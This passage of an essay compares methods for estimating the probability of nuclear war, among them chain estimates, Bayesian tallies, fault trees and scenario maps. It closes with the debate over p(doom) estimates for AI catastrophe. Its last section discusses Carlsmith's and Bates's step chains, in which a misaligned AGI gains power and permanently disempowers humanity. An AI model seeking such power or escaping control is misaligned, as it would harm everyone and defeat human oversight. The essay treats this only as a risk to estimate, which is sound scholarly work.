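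His reason was that the optimists had been missing important facts. They didn't know about the tactical weapons on the island, or that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. American destroyers used small depth charges to force one of these submarines to surface, and its captain thought he was under attack. According to a member of the crew, whose account became public only in 2002, the captain ordered his men to arm the nuclear torpedo before others on board calmed him down.

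The optimists also didn't know some reassuring facts. Moscow had sent its commander in Cuba instructions that barred him from using any nuclear weapons, and had held back a second set that would have allowed it. But orders were an unreliable safeguard that week, because the commander's deputies shot down an American U-2 spy plane without the required permission. All this supports a figure above Bundy's, but it doesn't show that 10 percent is the lowest reasonable estimate.

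If Bundy's 1 percent is restored as the low end, every later figure at that end falls by a factor of ten, because the estimate multiplies the probabilities in the chain. The lowest estimate for full-scale war drops from 0.02 to 0.002 percent a year. Over the 78-year lifetime that Hellman uses, the chance falls from about 1 in 64 to 1 in 640. The highest estimate stays at roughly one in three over the same period, so the top of the annual range becomes 250 times the bottom instead of 25 times.

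Hellman might reply that the risk is still too high. He cites a design standard for modern reactors of at most one catastrophic failure in a million years, and 0.002 percent a year is twenty times that. His case depends more on this comparison than on the exact number, and here the comparison holds despite a large error in one input. It would be less secure if several inputs were too high.

The fourth step, which multiplies the result by another 10 to 50 percent, also depends on a judgement. Hellman suspects that Kennedy meant full-scale nuclear war when he spoke of war. If so, the third step already covers full-scale war, and the fourth makes the estimate too low. Hellman included it anyway to avoid looking alarmist, but has since stopped making such cautious adjustments. Without it, his estimate for full-scale war would have been 0.2 to 1 percent a year. A different reading of one remark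 by Kennedy therefore raises the bottom of the range tenfold and doubles the top.

### Lundgren's Bayesian calculation

In *What Are the Odds*, Carl Lundgren adds a way to learn from crises and accidents that ended peacefully. He represents his belief about a probability by two numbers, *a* and *b*, which work like a tally of the times an event happened and the times it didn't. The estimate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each new observation adds one to *a* or *b*.

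For the Cuban crisis, he starts halfway between Bundy's 1 percent and the middle of Kennedy's range, which gives 21.3 percent. He supposes that a nuclear war would have needed a major military provocation first, such as an American invasion, and that such a provocation would have led to nuclear war half the time. The chance of the provocation must then have been 42.7 percent, which corresponds to a tally of 0.5 for and 0.672 against. No provocation on that scale occurred, so the second number rises by one:

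0.5 / (0.5 + 1.672) × 0.5 ≈ 0.115

The peaceful ending cut the estimate almost in half, from 21.3 to 11.5 percent. The effect is large because the starting tally adds up to little more than one observation, so the new one counts for almost as much as the whole tally. Someone who instead gave equal credence to Bundy's figure and to the middle of Kennedy's range would start from the same average but end up at about 16 percent after applying Bayes's rule to the absence of war.

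Lundgren then assumes that the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as a second Cuban crisis. This gives a 14.3 percent chance that a provocation during some crisis would have led to nuclear war.

Lundgren adds the risk from accidents and false alarms. He uses a list of twenty mishaps compiled by Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, and assumes that the more secretive Soviet side had about as many. He weights each mishap by how easily someone could have mistaken it for an attack. A false warning of incoming missiles counts five times as much as an ordinary mishap during a crisis, because leaders would have had fifteen minutes or less to find the error. The weights add up to 100 units, which include only one real mistake. He starts from a tally of 0.5 mistakes and 4.5 non-mistakes, so the chance of a mistake per unit becomes 1.5/105, or 1.4 percent.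 He multiplies this by his own estimates of how likely each kind of mistake was to lead to war, and arrives at 34.9 percent for the Cold War.

Lundgren counts only one incident as a mistake, and that classification is debatable. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence. Lundgren calls this a mistake by the Soviet command, because it had set up an error-prone system and Petrov broke with standard procedure by reporting a false alarm. One could just as well count it as a mishap that somebody caught in time. Lundgren reports that excluding the incident lowers the chance of a mistake per unit to 0.5 percent and the figure for mishaps to 14.6 percent.

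Together, provocations and mishaps give a 44.3 percent chance of nuclear war over the 44 years of the Cold War, or about 1.3 percent a year. Leaving out the Petrov incident lowers the total to about 27 percent. Lundgren's total of 60.9 percent also includes crises and mishaps that could have happened by chance but didn't, and a conventional world war that turned nuclear. He assumes that such a war would have had a 65 percent chance of turning nuclear.

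Lundgren tested his 44.3 percent estimate by halving or doubling seven of his inputs. The result is 7.3 percent if all seven changes are optimistic and 91.2 percent if all are pessimistic. He argues that such ranges don't let people believe whatever they like, just as a forecast of 70 degrees with a range of 60 to 80 doesn't allow anyone to assume 60 because they prefer it. He is right about that, but meteorologists can check their ranges against thousands of days, while nobody can check his, and most of his inputs are his own judgements.

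### A model of accidental escalation

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines one route to nuclear war in more detail. An inadvertent war begins when Russia or the United States wrongly concludes that the other has attacked and launches its missiles in what it believes is a counterattack. The June 2013 preprint sets out the ways this could happen as a fault tree, a diagram that connects causes with AND and OR. It multiplies the probabilities when a disaster needs several conditions at once, and adds the rates when any one of several events would be enough.

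The tree follows the American procedure for handling warnings. When a sensor picks up a possible attack, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are highly confident the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who decides whether to launch before incoming missiles can disrupt the response. The model treats the Russian procedure as equivalent. It also assumes that during a crisis both countries would act on a warning from only one type of sensor, which saves time but lets more false alarms through.

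Some of the inputs are counts. Between 1977 and 1983, the American system produced 43 to 255 Missile Display Conferences a year. It produced two Threat Assessment Conferences in each of three of those years and none in the other four. Barrett and colleagues take the chance of a crisis from Hellman, with 2 percent a year as the most likely value and 6 percent as the highest.

There is no comparable count for the last two steps, in which operators take a false alarm to the president and he orders a launch. For steps like these, the model starts with every probability from zero to one equally likely. It then lowers the estimate for each occasion when the step could have happened and didn't. After *n* such occasions, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), so ten would give about 8 percent.

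Barrett and colleagues point out an odd side effect of this. If false alarms had been rarer, operators would have had fewer chances to judge one correctly, so the model would give a higher probability that they would misjudge the next one. This offsets part of the benefit of having fewer false alarms. The effect comes from having so little data, since a clean record is no reason to think that a warning system has worse operators.

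The model draws 10,000 sets of inputs at random from their ranges and calculates the annual probability of war for each. The median is 0.9 percent and the mean is 2 percent, because a few very high results pull the mean up. The 90 percent interval runs from 0.02 to 7 percent, a 350-fold range. On the assumption that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 percent and the interval runs from 0.001 to 5 percent, a 5,000-fold range.

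Four inputs account for much of this uncertainty: how long leaders have to decide, how many false alarms reach a Threat Assessment Conference, whether the apparent attack comes from land-based or submarine missiles, and how likely leaders are to launch when a false warning reaches them. The chance of nuclear terrorism is also very uncertain, but it hardly affects the result because ordinary false alarms are much more common. Better records could reduce the uncertainty about the number of false alarms, but they would reduce the uncertainty about a leader's choice much less, and Pauly and McDermott's argument applies to that choice.

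The years without a nuclear war make the top of the interval hard to believe as a long-run average. Graves calculates that a constant probability of 7 percent a year would have made a war by 2019 about 99 percent likely. But the model leaves out many ways the system could fail, and including them would raise the estimate. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to particular values than to ranges and trends.

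They also used the model to compare two safety measures. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, missiles would take longer to arrive and leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm. The median would then fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If both lowered their alert levels half the time, it would fall to 0.5 percent. The second result follows almost directly from the assumption that a false alarm could never lead to a launch while alert levels were lowered. The first is more informative, because it depends on how quickly operators resolve an alarm compared with how quickly a missile arrives. Pelopidas and Egeland deny that governments can derive safety measures from risk analysis. The first result looks like a partial counterexample, because a government could learn from it that distance matters without trusting the 0.9 percent estimate.

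### How much the agreement is worth

Hellman's range for nuclear use reaches 1 percent a year, Lundgren's figure for crises and mishaps is 1.3 percent, and the median of the false-alarm model is 0.9 percent. These estimates share much of their evidence, so they don't independently confirm one another. Hellman and Lundgren both rely on what Kennedy and Bundy said about the Cuban crisis, and the false-alarm model takes the frequency of crises from Hellman. If the Cuban crisis was much less dangerous than Kennedy thought, or if crises like it happen only once in two centuries, at least two of the estimates are too high.

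The estimates also cover partly different dangers, so even correct ones need not match. Hellman's covers crises, the false-alarm model's covers mistaken warnings in crises and in calm periods, and Lundgren's covers both crises and mistaken warnings.

### Pumps and presidents

PRA became trusted through its use on machines. Engineers can run a thousand cooling pumps until they fail, but they can't repeat the Cuban missile crisis to see how often it would lead to war. Hellman acknowledges two further differences. A pump either works or doesn't, whereas crises vary by degrees, and it is often hard to tell which of two was more dangerous. Nuclear war also depends on many human factors, including alliances, domestic politics, drinking and mental illness.

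Unlike pumps, people also change their behaviour after an accident. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline, and it may have made later leaders more careful. If so, one in three is too high for the chance that a dangerous event over Cuba becomes a crisis. Hellman replied that the two later events would not have happened if leaders had learned enough. He assumed that the two effects cancel out, but three events are too few to show whether they do. Changes in behaviour can also raise the risk. Lundgren says both countries moved toward launch on warning in the 1970s, and estimates that a crisis like Cuba would then have had a 36.9 percent chance of causing nuclear war, up from 14.1 percent in 1962.

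Much of the relevant evidence is also secret. Bennett, who wrote about case studies for the same Johns Hopkins book as Scouras and Hellman, says the known close calls are a biased and incomplete sample because governments keep so many classified. He thinks a fuller list could help to set a lower bound on the risk, but that case studies can't give precise estimates of past danger. Baum helped to build the false-alarm model and later a broader one, but in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (2018) he accepts that nuclear war is difficult to analyse as a risk. He still thinks quantitative evaluation should arguably be central to decisions about disarmament and alert levels, because those decisions trade one risk against another.

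Some of Hellman's rough figures show how a biased sample can mislead. He puts the chance that the submarine would have fired its torpedo at around 25 percent, since one of the two officers wanted to use it. In 1999, a British general refused an American general's order to confront Russian troops at Pristina airport in Kosovo. Hellman's first guess at the chance that the British general would have agreed with the order is 50 percent, because one of the two generals did. But incidents like these become famous because one officer stopped another. The proportion of officers in favour in such cases will always be one in two, however rare the incidents are and however reliably someone objects.

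To make up for the lack of tests, Hellman first proposes borrowing data, as an analyst could have done for Concorde. For steps that no crisis has reached, he suggests looking at war games and at failures of deterrence before the nuclear age, such as the start of the First World War. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 game in which the American defense secretary took part, the United States made limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviet side to accept a ceasefire. The Soviet side responded with an enormous salvo, and the first exchanges killed half a billion people in the game. Such games show that a plan for limited war can fail, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would, because the players aren't afraid of dying and most results are classified. Hellman wants governments to release more of the results, but the players' lack of fear would still limit what can be inferred from them.

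Hellman's main answer is that nobody needs much precision. If deterrence failed with a probability of one in 100 million a year, the risk would be acceptable. At 1 percent a year, a nuclear war would more likely than not happen in the lifetime of a child born today. An estimate wrong by a factor of ten can still distinguish between these. Following a suggestion from Scouras, Hellman now uses the simpler method of looking for upper and lower limits. He rejects 10 percent a year because sixty years without a nuclear war would then have been extremely lucky. He rejects 0.1 percent because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years, through some fifteen crises on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis, before a war became likely. That leaves 1 percent, by which he means roughly 0.3 to 3 percent.

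The lower limit depends on the same judgement as before. With one such crisis every 66 years, an annual probability of 0.1 percent means each crisis has about a 7 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. Anyone who thinks 7 percent is too low will agree with Hellman that 0.1 percent is too low. On Bundy's figure, the annual risk is about 0.015 percent, and the odds are about six to one that all fifteen crises would pass without a war. Hellman says he has informally asked about a thousand people, and that the vast majority find 10 percent too high and 0.1 percent too low. Many people therefore share his judgement, but few can have had evidence about how a crisis would end.

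That 1 percent is a long-run average. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compares the risk before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, the risk would rise from about 1 percent a year to about 17 percent. A government that knows only the average can't tell which of these risks it faces.

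Hellman doesn't claim that his analysis is complete. He cites George Apostolakis, a former nuclear regulator, who observed that PRA met with scepticism in every field he had seen adopt it, and gained acceptance as the analyses improved. For nuclear war, the estimate of how often crises occur is the part most likely to improve, because more crises can occur without a catastrophe. Hellman suggests that analysts could estimate and try to reduce the frequency of crises alone, which would answer the complaint that they are studying something that has never happened. But they would then have no figure for the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war, which Kennedy and Bundy appear to have disagreed about.

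## The case for analysing the risk without stating a total

Some analysts trace the ways a nuclear war could start and compare them where they can, but choose not to estimate a total probability. They doubt, as the sceptics do, that anyone can defend a total, but think each of these ways is still worth studying.

The most official study of this kind grew out of a request for a total. In 2008, Hellman proposed that leading scientific and engineering bodies estimate how often deterrence would fail. As Scouras recounts in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021), this eventually led Congress to require a study, which the Defense Department commissioned from the National Academies. The first report was *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The committee had to identify the risks, review earlier work, judge what quantitative and other methods could contribute,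 and examine the assumptions about nuclear risk behind American security strategy. Its task did not include a risk analysis, so the report discusses how to estimate the risk but does not give the estimate Hellman had proposed.

### What the committee concluded

The committee identified seven classes of scenario that might lead to nuclear war. In a preventive war, a state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger, and in a preemptive war, it attacks because it expects to be attacked very soon. An escalatory war grows out of a crisis or a conventional war. In a catalytic war, a third party draws two nuclear states into fighting each other. The other three are accidental war, unauthorized war, and misinformed war, in which leaders act on false information.

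These classes overlap, since an accident can also produce false information, and an analyst who added up their rates would count some wars twice. The committee says that its list is incomplete, and that analysts should include every class they can think of to avoid underestimating the risk. But a missing class doesn't invalidate a comparison between two classes on the list, which seems a good reason to trust comparisons more than totals.

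The committee's main conclusion about evidence is close to the sceptics' view. Nuclear wars are so rare that there is little direct evidence of their probability, and analysts often have only expert opinion. The National Academies call the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear", both because the uncertainties are large and because decision makers differ in their attitudes to risk. The second reason is weak, because leaders with different attitudes to risk would also react differently to figures for a single scenario, which the committee thinks can be useful. The size of the uncertainty matters more. Given the false-alarm model's interval of 0.02 to 7 percent a year, one official could call current policy tolerable and another could call it reckless.

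The committee thinks that risk analysis can help with many smaller questions, such as how reliable a country's nuclear stockpile is, how likely a border detector is to pick up a given level of radiation, and which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit and how often. Analysts can also use it to compare risks, or to work out how much different investments would reduce a risk. These are sensible uses, but the questions are mostly about equipment and security, where engineers can run tests. None of them requires predicting what a frightened leader would do, which was the hardest part of every estimate in the previous section.

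The committee did not reject numbers altogether. Its list of relevant methods includes PRA and order-of-magnitude estimates like the one Hellman now uses.

### What the American government already does

In the second phase, the committee held classified meetings over seven months to find out how the government analyses nuclear risks. It reported its findings in a short public version (National Academies, 2023) and an expanded one (National Academies, 2024). It found that agencies analyse many specific questions, such as threats, vulnerabilities and budgets, but few try to assess the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism.

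One exception is a tool at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Analysts there use it to assess the risk that deterrence will fail with each nuclear-armed adversary, and they update the assessments daily. The commander summarises them weekly for the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Early in the Ukraine crisis, the president received at least two direct briefings on them. The tool is qualitative, so the government was already judging the overall danger without calculating a probability.

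Defense Department requirements limit the tool to threats that nuclear-armed adversaries pose to vital American interests. It therefore leaves out minor conflicts and accidental or inadvertent launches, even though the false-alarm model deals only with inadvertent launch. Readers can find these omissions by checking the tool against the seven classes, but a single verbal or numerical rating would have hidden them.

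The committee didn't need a probability to find another gap in the government's estimates of what a nuclear war would do. The Defense Department's models concentrate on immediate effects of military interest, such as blast, and don't cover the political, economic and social effects, partly because nobody has issued a requirement to model them. The department must produce a written estimate of collateral damage before it uses conventional weapons, but the committee found that the equivalent requirement for nuclear weapons was narrower.

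Homeland Security goes further and uses PRA to assess the risk of nuclear terrorism, which is also unprecedented. That doesn't show that PRA works for unprecedented events. Scouras notes that a scientific review criticised the department's earlier assessment of bioterrorism as fundamentally flawed. According to the National Academies, other agencies either didn't know about the Homeland Security and Strategic Command assessments or dismissed them. Better analysis may therefore change little unless somebody in government wants it.

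### Studying a question that may have no answer

Scouras, who served on the committee during its first phase, had already asked whether studying the risk could be useful even if nobody ever determined it. He compared the idea to Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything".

His main reason is that governments already act on mostly intuitive beliefs about the risk. Ronald Reagan proposed missile defences in 1983 to reduce the danger of nuclear war. George W. Bush argued in 2002 that the United States could not rely on deterring rogue states and terrorists, and so might have to attack first. In 2009, Barack Obama said that the risk of a nuclear attack had gone up, and called for a world without nuclear weapons. All three thought that deterrence might fail, but they worried about different paths to nuclear use and had different remedies in mind, so a better estimate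 of the total would probably not have settled which of them was right.

A single measure can also hide where the danger comes from. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets a Doomsday Clock to show how close the world is to catastrophe. In 1991, it moved the clock back to seventeen minutes to midnight, the safest setting up to then. In August of that year, plotters tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and for a time it was unclear who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Scouras points out that the clock can't show short, dangerous episodes like this one. An average annual probability doesn't show them either.

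He also objects to multiplying the probability of a nuclear event by its consequences to get one figure for risk. Suppose a terrorist bomb has a 1 percent chance of killing 100,000 people, and an all-out war has a 0.001 percent chance of killing 100 million. Both come to 1,000 expected deaths, but guarding nuclear material would reduce the first risk much more than the second.

Scouras thinks it is useful to write down the possible outcomes and the steps that lead to each, even if the list has gaps and nobody assigns probabilities. Experts can then see where they disagree. He would also welcome an assessment that found the probability could be either high or low, because it would undermine the conventional belief that the risk of global nuclear war is safely low. He accepts that the risk may be impossible to quantify, but says analysts could still ask whether it is rising or falling, whether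 governments are doing enough to reduce it, or what its lower limit is.

He would still like a number, and calls quantification perhaps "the holy grail of risk assessment". He says that without an assessment we are "flying blind" about the need to reduce the risk, but also that governments shouldn't wait for a definitive assessment before taking prudent steps. These views are compatible if the steps are cheap and have no serious drawbacks. A government can improve a hotline without knowing the risk, but it has less reason to be confident about replacing deterrence.

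### Fourteen scenarios

The most detailed map of the paths comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, extended the approach of the false-alarm model to wars between any nuclear-armed states. They divided the ways a war could start into fourteen scenarios:

| How the war starts | Scenarios | Number |
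|---|---|---|
| A state knowingly strikes first | A direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis, each of which can escalate intentionally or inadvertently | 6 |
| A state mistakes a nuclear explosion for an act of war | An unauthorized detonation, a bomb built by a non-state group, an accident at home, an accident abroad | 4 |
| A state believes a false alarm | A military exercise, a nonmilitary event, human error, a technical fault | 4 |

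The total rate of nuclear war is then the sum of two products:

rate of war = (rate of threats × P(first strike, given a threat)) + (rate of false beliefs × P(launch, given a false belief))

A threat here means anything short of a nuclear attack that could provoke a first strike, and a false belief means wrongly thinking that a nuclear attack has begun. Baum and colleagues gave no values for these terms. Instead they compiled sixty historical incidents, including the Second World War, and sorted them by scenario. They found no incidents for two of the fourteen scenarios, an accidental detonation abroad and a proxy war that escalates inadvertently.

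To turn the incidents into probabilities, Baum and colleagues would have needed to judge how close each one came to nuclear war, and experts disagree about that. Some historians think many incidents came quite close, while at least one thinks none has done so since 1945. Accounts of a single incident can also conflict. The communications officer on the Soviet submarine near Cuba later said that the crew had never been close to launching the torpedo intentionally, but other accounts say that the captain nearly did. Baum and colleagues concluded that any estimates they made at that stage would involve a lot of guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. They still say that analysts can quantify the probability of nuclear war, and they name it as a task for later research.

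Baum and colleagues argue that the number of scenarios raises questions about how reliable deterrence is. Deterrence should work best against intentional escalation, which accounts for only three of the fourteen scenarios, while the other eleven all involve some kind of mistake. This is weak evidence, because the number of scenarios depends on how the analyst divides them. Accidental detonations, for example, count twice only because the model separates those at home from those abroad. The three intentional scenarios could easily be more likely than the other eleven together, and Baum and colleagues agree that the reliability of deterrence can't be settled without probabilities.

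The model is more useful for finding remedies, which does not require putting a number on the risk. A government can make false alarms from military exercises less likely by avoiding provocative exercises when tensions are high. Human error depends more on training and morale, and technical faults depend more on the equipment the government buys.

In October 2022, during the argument over Russian nuclear threats, Baum defended Bayesian estimates against Podvig, but he didn't expect any clarity about how large the probability was. He thought governments could make sound policy without that clarity. So someone can decline to give a total and still think the probability exists.

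### Ratios and budgets

A sceptic can object that people who compare paths are still using probabilities. Baum and colleagues give the example of keeping nuclear forces on high alert, which is supposed to deter a deliberate attack but makes an accidental launch more likely. The best alert level depends on how likely the two kinds of war are relative to each other.

Suppose that lowering the alert level would halve the rate of mistaken war, *M*, and raise the rate of deliberate war, *D*, by a tenth. It would reduce the total risk if

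0.5 × *M* > 0.1 × *D*, or *M* > 0.2 × *D*

The government would have to believe that a mistaken war is more than one-fifth as likely as a deliberate one, but it wouldn't have to know whether the total risk is 0.01 percent or 1 percent a year. That is an advantage, though the sceptic can still ask how anyone would know the ratio. If the evidence is too poor to estimate either rate, it will usually be too poor to compare them.

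Comparisons along a single path are easier, because halving the probability of any one step halves the rate for the whole path, whatever the other values are. A measure that reduces the risk on some paths and increases it on none is even easier to assess. Baum and colleagues suggest that lower tensions, a stronger norm against using nuclear weapons and more reliable weapons systems would help in many scenarios at once. The difficult choices reduce one danger but increase another. The disagreement between people who want to cut stockpiles and people who want to resume testing involves such a choice, so a list of paths won't resolve it.

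The National Academies accept that comparisons need probabilities, and they recommend that analysts assess how events depend on one another, "ideally quantitatively". They doubt only the overall figure.

Supporters of estimates can object that a government needs the total to decide how much to spend. A programme that cut the risk of nuclear war by a tenth would lower the annual probability by 1 in 1,000 if the risk is 1 percent a year, but by only 1 in 100,000 if it is 0.01 percent. The programme is worth a hundred times as much in the first case, and comparing paths can't show which case is real. Baum and colleagues concede much of this, saying that nuclear war deserves more attention the more likely it is, and that their model can't identify the most effective policies without probabilities.

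Scouras's suggestion of a lower limit could help, because if a programme is worth its cost even at the lowest plausible risk, a government can go ahead without knowing the true figure. An analyst can set a lower limit without covering every path to nuclear war, but she needs a defensible minimum probability for every step of at least one path. That includes the step from a crisis to the use of a weapon, on which Kennedy and Bundy seem to have disagreed. Setting a lower limit therefore raises the same problem that the analysts hoped to avoid.

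The National Academies answer that decisions depend on preferences, law, politics and budgets as well as risk. This is true, but it leaves open how much weight to give the risk. Analysing the risk without stating a total is more useful once a government has decided how much to spend on preventing nuclear war, because it can then use comparisons to divide the money. The size of the budget would still depend on the kind of intuition that Scouras wanted to improve on.

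## The same dispute over AI catastrophe

Estimates of the danger from AI, often called p(doom), have met much the same objection as estimates of nuclear war. The policy paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes several. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, put the probability that AI turns out catastrophic at 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that can outperform people at every task.

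The policy paper quotes these figures without a deadline, so they can't be compared directly with the ones for nuclear war, most of which were around 1 percent a year or less. They look much higher, but a 20 percent chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.2 percent a year, and over twenty years it is about 1.1 percent. The events differ too, because the survey's figure assumes that the machine exists, and "catastrophic" may cover much less than extinction. Bengio's figure was also two years old when the paper quoted it, so it is a poor guide to his view by then. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, says there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and that each figure reflects one person's views on, for example, how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control.

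In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use these numbers. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, everyone would ask for the evidence, and people should do the same with AI. They say that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. She can point to similar past cases (induction), derive the probability from a theory that people trust (deduction), or rely on her own judgement. They argue that none of these works for AI.

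### Looking for similar cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Even here, no reference class is uniquely correct, but choosing another set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. The choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has argued that a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent but still belonged to several broader classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements.

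Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these cases differ in degree, but they put human extinction from AI far beyond anything in Tetlock's range. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and whether people would lose control of it.

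This resembles Podvig's objection to nuclear estimates, but the shortage of cases is worse, because analysts of nuclear war lack cases mainly for the last steps, while analysts of AI catastrophe lack them from the first step, which involves a machine that nobody has built.

The blogger Scott Alexander had offered a partial reply a few months earlier in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that the estimate for AI should start low because most technologies don't destroy the world. But he says AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so we can't treat it as a typical technology and just count how often past technologies have destroyed the world.

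Suppose we count a thousand major technologies anyway, none of which destroyed the world. The false-alarm model gave steps that had never failed in *n* trials a failure probability of 1/(*n* + 2). The same rule gives about 0.1 percent for the next technology. With ten thousand technologies it would give 0.01 percent, and nobody can say which count is right. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20 percent, two hundred times the higher figure. If he started near either figure, almost all of his estimate comes from arguments about what makes AI different. That may be reasonable, but then the reference class contributes very little to the estimate, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor claim.

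### What asteroids have and AI lacks

A forecaster doesn't need similar cases if she has a good enough theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the probability of one doing so. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the relationship to impacts larger than any they have observed. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and destroy world agriculture. The estimate is the frequency of impacts above that energy.

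The same method breaks down for human behaviour, as titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shows with data on terrorism. More than 13,000 attacks over fifty years follow a power law, which means that the chance of an attack killing more than *x* people falls in proportion to *x* raised to some negative power:

P(deaths > *x*) ∝ *x*⁻ᵃ

Extending the trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next fifty years. The blogger titotal advises readers not to take this very seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the estimate extends it by another seven.

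Over that distance, an error of 0.1 in *a* changes the answer by a factor of 10⁰·⁷, or about five. In the terrorism data, the exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, a difference that changes the extrapolation by a factor of about 30 billion. So besides a large set of data, the forecaster needs a reason to think that the pattern will continue, such as the one physics provides for asteroids.

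Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither the data nor the physics to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to predict the computing power needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), which assume that it needs about as much as a human brain. They consider this assumption far shakier than those about asteroids. Even if it were right, it would help predict only when AGI arrives, not whether people would lose control of it.

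A reader who commented on the essay pointed out another difference between asteroids and AI. People don't affect how often asteroids head for the Earth, so scientists can estimate the risk without any deflection programme, and then how much a programme would reduce it. AI risk has no such baseline because people create all of it, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions.

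Likewise, an estimate of 1 percent a year for nuclear war already reflects the effects of the hotline, the electronic locks and the caution of frightened leaders. A low estimate for nuclear war or AI catastrophe therefore doesn't show that precautions are unnecessary, since it may be low because of them.

### A chain of six steps

A forecaster without a theory can still break her claim into steps and give a probability for each, as Hellman did for nuclear war. The best-known attempt for AI is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In 2021, he set out six steps that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe before 2070, and multiplied his probabilities for them to get about 5 percent. He later raised this estimate to about 10 percent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could not find a published account of which steps had changed, so readers could not examine the revision step by step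 as they could the first estimate.

Bates adapted the six steps for a prize competition and put them to 42 people in online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. His version has no deadline and assumes that someone has invented AGI. It covers only disasters in which AI gets out of control, not those in which people misuse it. An "aligned" system here is one that pursues the goals its builders intend. The table gives the average answer for each step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

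| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately tells the AGI to do something catastrophic | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
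| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six steps, multiplied** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Direct answer to the whole question** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The individual steps show where people disagree, which a single p(doom) would not. If the full group had given the experts' answer to the fifth step and kept its other answers, its total would have risen from 18.7 to about 25 percent, closing more than half of the gap between the two groups. So someone who wants to know why the self-described experts are more worried should ask what they think would stop a dangerous system from spreading its influence.

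But the chain contains less evidence than Hellman's, which at least began with a historical frequency, because every number here is a judgement. Companies clearly have strong incentives to build more capable AI, but there is no comparable evidence for the fifth step. Bates also admits that some of his questions were ambiguous and that respondents understood "alignment" differently.

Bates thinks that averaging the answers misleads even if every answer is sensible, because a single low probability anywhere in a chain makes the whole product low. Suppose a chain has three independent steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 90 or 10 percent. In one of the eight equally likely combinations, all three probabilities are high and the risk is 73 percent. In the other seven, the risk is 8 percent or less. The average is 12.5 percent, but the risk in most combinations is much lower.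 Using the survey responses, Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent, and gives 1.6 percent as his best estimate.

He is right that the average hides this. But someone who can't tell which of the eight combinations is the true one should still give the catastrophe a probability of 12.5 percent, because she would break even on a bet at that price. For the same reason, someone who takes the survey's spread of answers at face value should give it a probability of about 19 percent, the average over all the combinations, if the steps are independent. The 1.6 percent describes a typical combination and is too low as her degree of belief. Bates doesn't treat even 1.6 percent as negligible. He says he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation had that chance of killing him.

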